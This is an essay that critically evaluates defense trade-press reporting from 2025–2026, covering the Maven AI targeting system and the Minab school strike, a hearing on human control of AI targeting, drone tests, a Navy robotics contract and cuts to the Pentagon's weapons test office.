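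Livingstone's main interview is with Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, who blamed the school's closeness to a military site and not the AI. She makes clear that he had no inside knowledge of the strike, but she is less careful when she writes that former military officials "confirmed" his assessment in Semafor. That report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), relied on former officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. Their agreement supports his view, but the Pentagon had not yet given an official explanation. In November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that former officials held a similar view of the war as a whole. They said the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

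Old data and fast software could both have contributed. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar whom Small Wars Journal quotes, held both those who neglected the database and the officials behind Maven responsible: "other people built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". More than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon whether Maven helped to pick the school and whether a person checked the target, and showing that the database was outdated would not settle either question.

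Some of the numbers in the story have little to do with Minab. Livingstone reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Those figures, which measure object recognition in images, come from a 2024 Bloomberg report and were old by March 2026. If the military fired at coordinates from an outdated file, better image recognition might not have prevented the strike. Livingstone's example of an Air Force system that was "confidently wrong" dates from 2021.

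The full text, which Air Force Times also carried, quotes three people by name:

- Matviyuk, who spoke to Military Times;
- Major General Daniel Simpson, from a 2021 interview with Defense One;
- Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, from a panel at a think tank.

Amnesty International appears only as the source of a satellite analysis, and no independent AI researcher appears. The article includes no reply from the Pentagon or from Palantir, Maven's developer, and doesn't say that Livingstone asked for one. She also draws on seven other news outlets. CNN's finding about the coordinates and Politico's report that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian protection staff are better consulted and cited in the original.

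### The September hearing

Military Times returned to the subject on 16 September with *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), which Defense News also ran. The article covers a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that examines human rights but does not write legislation. Oliverio gives most prominence to Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, who told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

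Mysyshyn argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. The problem gets worse when one person supervises several systems at once. Mysyshyn added that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

The military's usual answer doesn't fully address this argument. In a clip broadcast by Democracy Now!, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and praised AI for doing in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Mysyshyn accepts that a human decides but doubts that the decision is worth much at that speed. Cooper could reply that faster analysis leaves officers more time to check a target. Judging between them would require knowing how long officers spend on each target and how often they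 reject one, and neither statement includes such figures.

Directive 3000.09 doesn't resolve the disagreement because it governs weapons, while Maven recommends targets to people. Oliverio makes this distinction herself. Lawmakers had also noticed the gap. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a House subcommittee's push for controls on AI used in "target development, weaponeering [matching a weapon to a target], or engagement recommendation". When a story about Maven cites the directive as the safeguard, readers should check whether the directive applies.

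The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses: Mysyshyn, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, and Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing is a good source for the critics' case but not for the military's. The page also has the full video, which is the source to cite for a witness's exact words or for arguments Oliverio left out.

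Her story links to that page, to Livingstone's article and to the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy. The link for the 2023 AI strategy leads to a Pentagon news article about it, so readers need one more step to reach the strategy itself. The link to Directive 3000.09 leads to the official file, whose web address contains no date. If the Pentagon posts a new version at the same address, the link in Oliverio's September 2026 story will open a version she had not seen. Readers will be able to tell only from the date on the first page.

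## Testing what companies and officials claim

A Defense News story about a new weapon or AI tool usually starts with an announcement from the company that makes it or the service that is buying it. Both want the product to look good, which doesn't make the announcement false. Five questions help to show how much it proves:

- Who is making the claim, and what do they gain if people believe it?
- Who measured the result?
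- What were the conditions?
- What is the comparison with?
- Does the reporter quote anyone who has no stake in the answer?

Most product stories leave at least one of these questions unanswered. A writer can still use the claim, with "the company says" in front of it. Comparing the story with the original announcement also shows what the reporter added.

### What the F-22 pilot decided

In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed Anduril's unmanned FQ-44 in flight. Stassis relied on a release about the test from the Air Force, which took part in it and is buying the FQ-44.

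The release, quoted in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026), describes the pilot "issuing high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A". The pilot decided what the drone should do and its software decided how to do it, but the software could have been left with almost any share of the decisions. If the order was to fly to a certain point and wait, the software had little to work out beyond the route. If the order was to attack a group of aircraft, the software may have chosen which one to attack first, which is much closer to selecting a target. Stassis gives no example of an order, and the Air Force's wording fits both cases, so the flight isn't evidence either way about whether the FQ-44 can choose targets.

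Stassis reports that the combat tasks were simulated, but she leaves out the word "single," which is in the release. That word matters because a pilot who can direct one drone during a planned demonstration may not be able to direct several while fighting.

The "first time" in D'Urso's headline is correct for this kind of drone. Crewed fighters had flown beside the FQ-44 over the summer without controlling it. But an F-22 pilot had already directed another drone, General Atomics' MQ-20, in October 2025. Defense One (2025) reported that the company believed this was the first demonstration of its kind with an F-22. General Atomics had paid for its part in the work and was competing for the Air Force's drone contract at the time, so it had an interest in claiming a first. Stassis avoids the problem by not calling the FQ-44 flight a first.

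She adds mainly background on the programme to the release. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready drones of this type by 2032, and an eventual fleet of 1,000. In July the FQ-44 fired a weapon at a simulated target, and in September General Atomics delivered its rival aircraft to a base in Nevada. These details give the test context but don't check it. She quotes only Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, who praises "unprecedented speed" without naming a slower programme for comparison. A former test pilot with no connection to the project could have suggested what to ask about the pilot's workload.

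### Gecko's $300 million

The same day, Defense News carried a story about robots that inspect warships. In *US Navy, Gecko Robotics surge AI maintenance contract to $300M*, Simkins (2026) and Riley Ceder reported that the Navy was raising the value of Gecko's contract to "up to $300 million", but the headline omits "up to". The story puts the original deal at $54 million, while other outlets put it at $71 million.

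In March, Gecko Robotics (2026) announced a five-year contract with a $71 million ceiling, including a first award of up to $54 million for work on 18 ships of the Pacific Fleet. The ceiling rose to $300 million in October, according to the company's release, which appears in full as Seapower Magazine's *Gecko Robotics’ Contract More than Quadruples to $300 Million* (2026). The ceiling grew a little more than fourfold, but Simkins and Ceder compared the new ceiling with the first award, which makes the contract seem to have grown more than fivefold.

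The Navy has not committed to spending any of these amounts. Under an "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contract, the government places orders as it needs them and normally promises to buy only a small minimum. According to Gecko's March release, all the services can order through this contract, so even money spent under it may not be the Navy's. Neither Simkins and Ceder nor the October release gives the value of orders so far. Readers can look for that value in USAspending, the government's public spending database, although military contracts appear there after a delay.

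A reader would have had trouble checking the March agreement through the October story. Where the story mentions the agreement, the link on the word "reached" leads to Apple's home page, presumably because it is a leftover placeholder. The natural target was the publication's own report of the first deal, *US Navy taps Gecko Robotics to help remedy maintenance headaches* (Simkins, 2026).

Other trade outlets reported the contract's value both more and less accurately than Defense News. In March, Defense One's *US Navy to use wall-climbing robots to inspect ships* (2026) reported that the Navy and the General Services Administration, a federal buying agency, "will pay" Gecko $71 million, although that figure was the maximum they could pay. Janes used the word "ceiling" in its report of the same deal, and MarineLink's *Gecko Robotics' USN Contract Expands to $300m* (2026) used it in October.

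Gecko's performance figures are harder to check. The company says its technology can find structural problems "up to 50 times faster than traditional methods" and save up to $8 million in repairs per ship. Simkins and Ceder quote this and rightly attribute it to the release. But Gecko doesn't say who measured the speed, on which ships, or whether $8 million is an average or the best case. It was already using the figure of 50 in March, before it started on the 18 ships, so the figure can't come from that work.

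Even if the figure is right, it applies only to inspections. After a robot has scanned its deck in a day, a ship can still wait months for parts, workers or a dry dock. Readers could draw this objection from the story itself, which ends with a quotation from Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, whose plan for getting more ships ready includes spare parts, training and upgrades as well as shorter maintenance.

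Simkins and Ceder improved on the release in some ways. They left out Gecko's boast that the larger contract signals "the Pentagon’s confidence" in its robots, and they added figures from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. It found that the readiness of amphibious warships fell to 46% between 2011 and 2020. Readiness reportedly stood at 41% in August 2025. These figures show that the Navy has a serious maintenance problem, but not that Gecko can solve it. Elsewhere, the reporters say in their own voice that Gecko's Komodo robot removes the need to dig into deck coatings. This is also the company's claim, but a reader would assume the reporters had checked it.

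### Intelic's interceptor

Reuters had more than a press release to work from in *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (Deutsch and Biesemans, 2026). The article describes a test at a disused airbase in the Netherlands, where a Reuters photographer took pictures on 30 September. Defense News ran the story a week later. The company, Intelic, makes software called Nexus that connects drones and sensors from different manufacturers.

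In the test, Nexus combined data from other companies' radars, sensors and cameras and identified an approaching object as an enemy attack. A reconnaissance drone confirmed this with image recognition. A person then decided to launch an interceptor drone, which AI guided to the target.

Intelic's chief executive, Maurits Korthals Altes, told Reuters that the process could be fully autonomous. Deutsch and Biesemans attribute the claim and make clear that a human made the launch decision, so readers can distinguish what happened from what might be possible. The test can't show how well the system would perform without the human, and one successful interception can't establish a success rate. Recognising a mock enemy is also easier than distinguishing it from friendly drones and civilian aircraft. A harder test would include both and count how often the software mistook one for a target.

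The headline is about Ukraine, but the test took place beside the North Sea. Intelic has an office in Kyiv, and Reuters reports that it is helping Ukrainian forces. The claim that Ukrainian brigades can connect all their drones in one system comes from Anika Kempter, a senior engineer at the company. Before relying on that claim, a reader would want to hear from a brigade that uses Nexus, and ideally learn how many types of drone it has connected. Intelic also has a €30 million contract with the Dutch Defence Ministry to improve Dutch air defenses. The contract is some evidence in Intelic's favour, because the ministry presumably looked at the software before buying it, but the ministry also has an interest in defending its purchase.

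The independent numbers in the story come from the Kiel Institute, a German research body that tracks aid to Ukraine. European aid for drones rose from €400 million in 2022 to €1.6 billion in the first four months of 2026. Like the Navy's readiness figures, these numbers show demand for a product, not how well it works. Readers can easily give a company's number more credence because a reliable one appears a few paragraphs away.

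### The Pentagon's test office

Reporters can rarely measure a weapon's performance themselves. Congress requires the Pentagon to have an office that oversees tests of major weapons, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. It aims to ensure that the weapons work and can be maintained before the government spends billions on them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The office is useful for checking claims because it neither makes the weapon nor belongs to the service that wants it. Critics of cuts to the office, including its former chief scientist Greg Zacharias, feared the loss of an "honest broker", in the words of the headline of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

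In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 people to about 46. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), it would keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had employed 82 civilians and 12 military personnel, so it would lose nearly two-thirds of its civilians while its military staff grew slightly. That could affect the office's independence, since officers usually return to the services whose weapons they evaluated.

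"Halved" is accurate for the office's own staff but leaves out its contractors. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported that the Institute for Defense Analyses, which supported the office, had received notice ending all its tasks there. Zacharias, who said perhaps 250 testers were affected, spoke of an 80% reduction in manpower. Both figures can be right because they cover different groups of people.

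Two days after the cut was announced, Defense News published *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025). Sources told Albon that the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, had at least partly triggered the decision. One source said that a realistic test would involve hundreds of warheads, with countermeasures and cyberattacks, which is usually more than a programme and a service's own testers can arrange.

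The five questions apply to this story too. The sources are unnamed, and people close to a testing office have good reason to dislike cuts to it. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told CNN that the decision "has nothing to do with Golden Dome", in a report carried by KVIA, a local television station. Zacharias and another former official thought the cuts came from a wish to field programmes such as Golden Dome quickly, but Zacharias had left the office in 2021 and was probably inferring the motive. Albon's main finding is safest to cite as something that sources told Defense News and the Pentagon denied. The summary above the story is also wrong that Hegseth decided to "shutter" the office, which still exists.

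Albon's reporting on the likely effects has held up better. One source speculated that a much smaller staff could let the Pentagon shorten the list of programmes the office oversees. Two Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth that the Pentagon had removed 94 of the 251 programmes by October 2025, according to *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Some of the 94 may be linked to Golden Dome. (The office also once had 94 staff, but this is a coincidence.) The source evidently understood how the office worked, though this doesn't show what Hegseth was thinking.

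Critics' numbers need the same care as the Pentagon's. Hegseth said the cuts would save $300 million a year, and the two lawmakers warned that the cuts put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk. The $74.5 billion is spending that would get less scrutiny, not an estimate of waste, so subtracting one figure from the other makes no sense.

The Pentagon next decided to end its public weapons testing reports. Terrill (2026) covered the decision that August in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, a story that Defense News also received. The Government Accountability Office may provide some of the missing information, since Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published a letter that month about an audit of the test office. Among the subjects of the three October stories, the decision mainly affects the FQ-44, a major American weapon. The office was never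 likely to test Gecko's deck scanner, and testing Intelic's software is up to the Dutch.

### Advertisers, readers and sources

The obvious reason to doubt Defense News is that the same companies can be its readers, advertisers and subjects. Besides sponsored material and press releases, its menu lists, under "Industry", the Top 100, a yearly ranking of defense companies by military revenue, and a Pitch Desk. Links to both appeared above the Gecko story, and one read "Send us your pitch". That invitation may be partly for freelance writers, but its place in the menu suggests that companies are welcome to use it.

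Neither feature shows that a company can buy favourable coverage. Reporters everywhere receive pitches, and one who accepts a pitch can still call a critic. The Top 100 is useful for identifying the big contractors, though a high rank doesn't mean a company's products are good. The ranking does give the publisher a reason to stay on good terms with the companies in it. Officials are also contributors, and the Caudle quotation in the Gecko story comes from an opinion article the admiral wrote for Military Times.

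Critics of trade publications say they avoid offending the industries they depend on. This argument about incentives applies as much to Janes or Seapower as to Defense News. Evidence against Defense News in particular would be a story that editors dropped or softened after an advertiser complained. The faults in the October stories aren't evidence of that, because a hurried reporter on a paper with no advertisers could easily have mixed up two contract figures or quoted only the Air Force secretary. The company's 2016 story about its own sale, which didn't mention layoffs, is harder to excuse, but the conflict of interest there involved its owner rather than an advertiser.

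Defense News also has a commercial reason to be accurate, because many of its readers buy or build these systems, and an engineer at a rival firm will notice a false claim about a drone. This protects outsiders less, because reporters can leave out explanations that specialists don't need. If a report doesn't explain that "up to $300 million" is a ceiling, which a contracting officer already knows, a student may cite the figure as a sale.

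Albon's and Terrill's stories are the best evidence of independence here, because both must have been unwelcome at the Pentagon. But they are mainly about officials, and reporting that a large advertiser's weapon had failed would be a harder test. Albon has also left, so her work is better evidence about Defense News in 2025 than about the smaller newsroom of late 2026. The shortage of reporters with time to call a second source seems to be a bigger problem than pressure from advertisers. Readers who suspect pressure in a particular case can at least check whether the company in the story has sponsored a white paper or event on the site.

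The Pentagon has made it harder for reporters to check claims with a second source. In October 2025 most news organisations with Pentagon credentials handed them in instead of accepting new press rules. The rules let the department treat reporters as security risks for seeking information it had not approved for release, even if the information was unclassified. It is unclear whether Defense News's reporters gave up their credentials.

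The rules most directly affect reporting like Albon's, which came out five months before them and relied on people talking without permission. They don't explain why the FQ-44 story was thin, since a reporter can call a retired test pilot without a Pentagon badge. But a reporter without a badge can't stop an official in the corridor to ask what a "high-level directive" was, and has to rely more on written answers. In stories published since then, "told Defense News" suggests that a reporter had the chance to ask a question, which "said in a release" does not.
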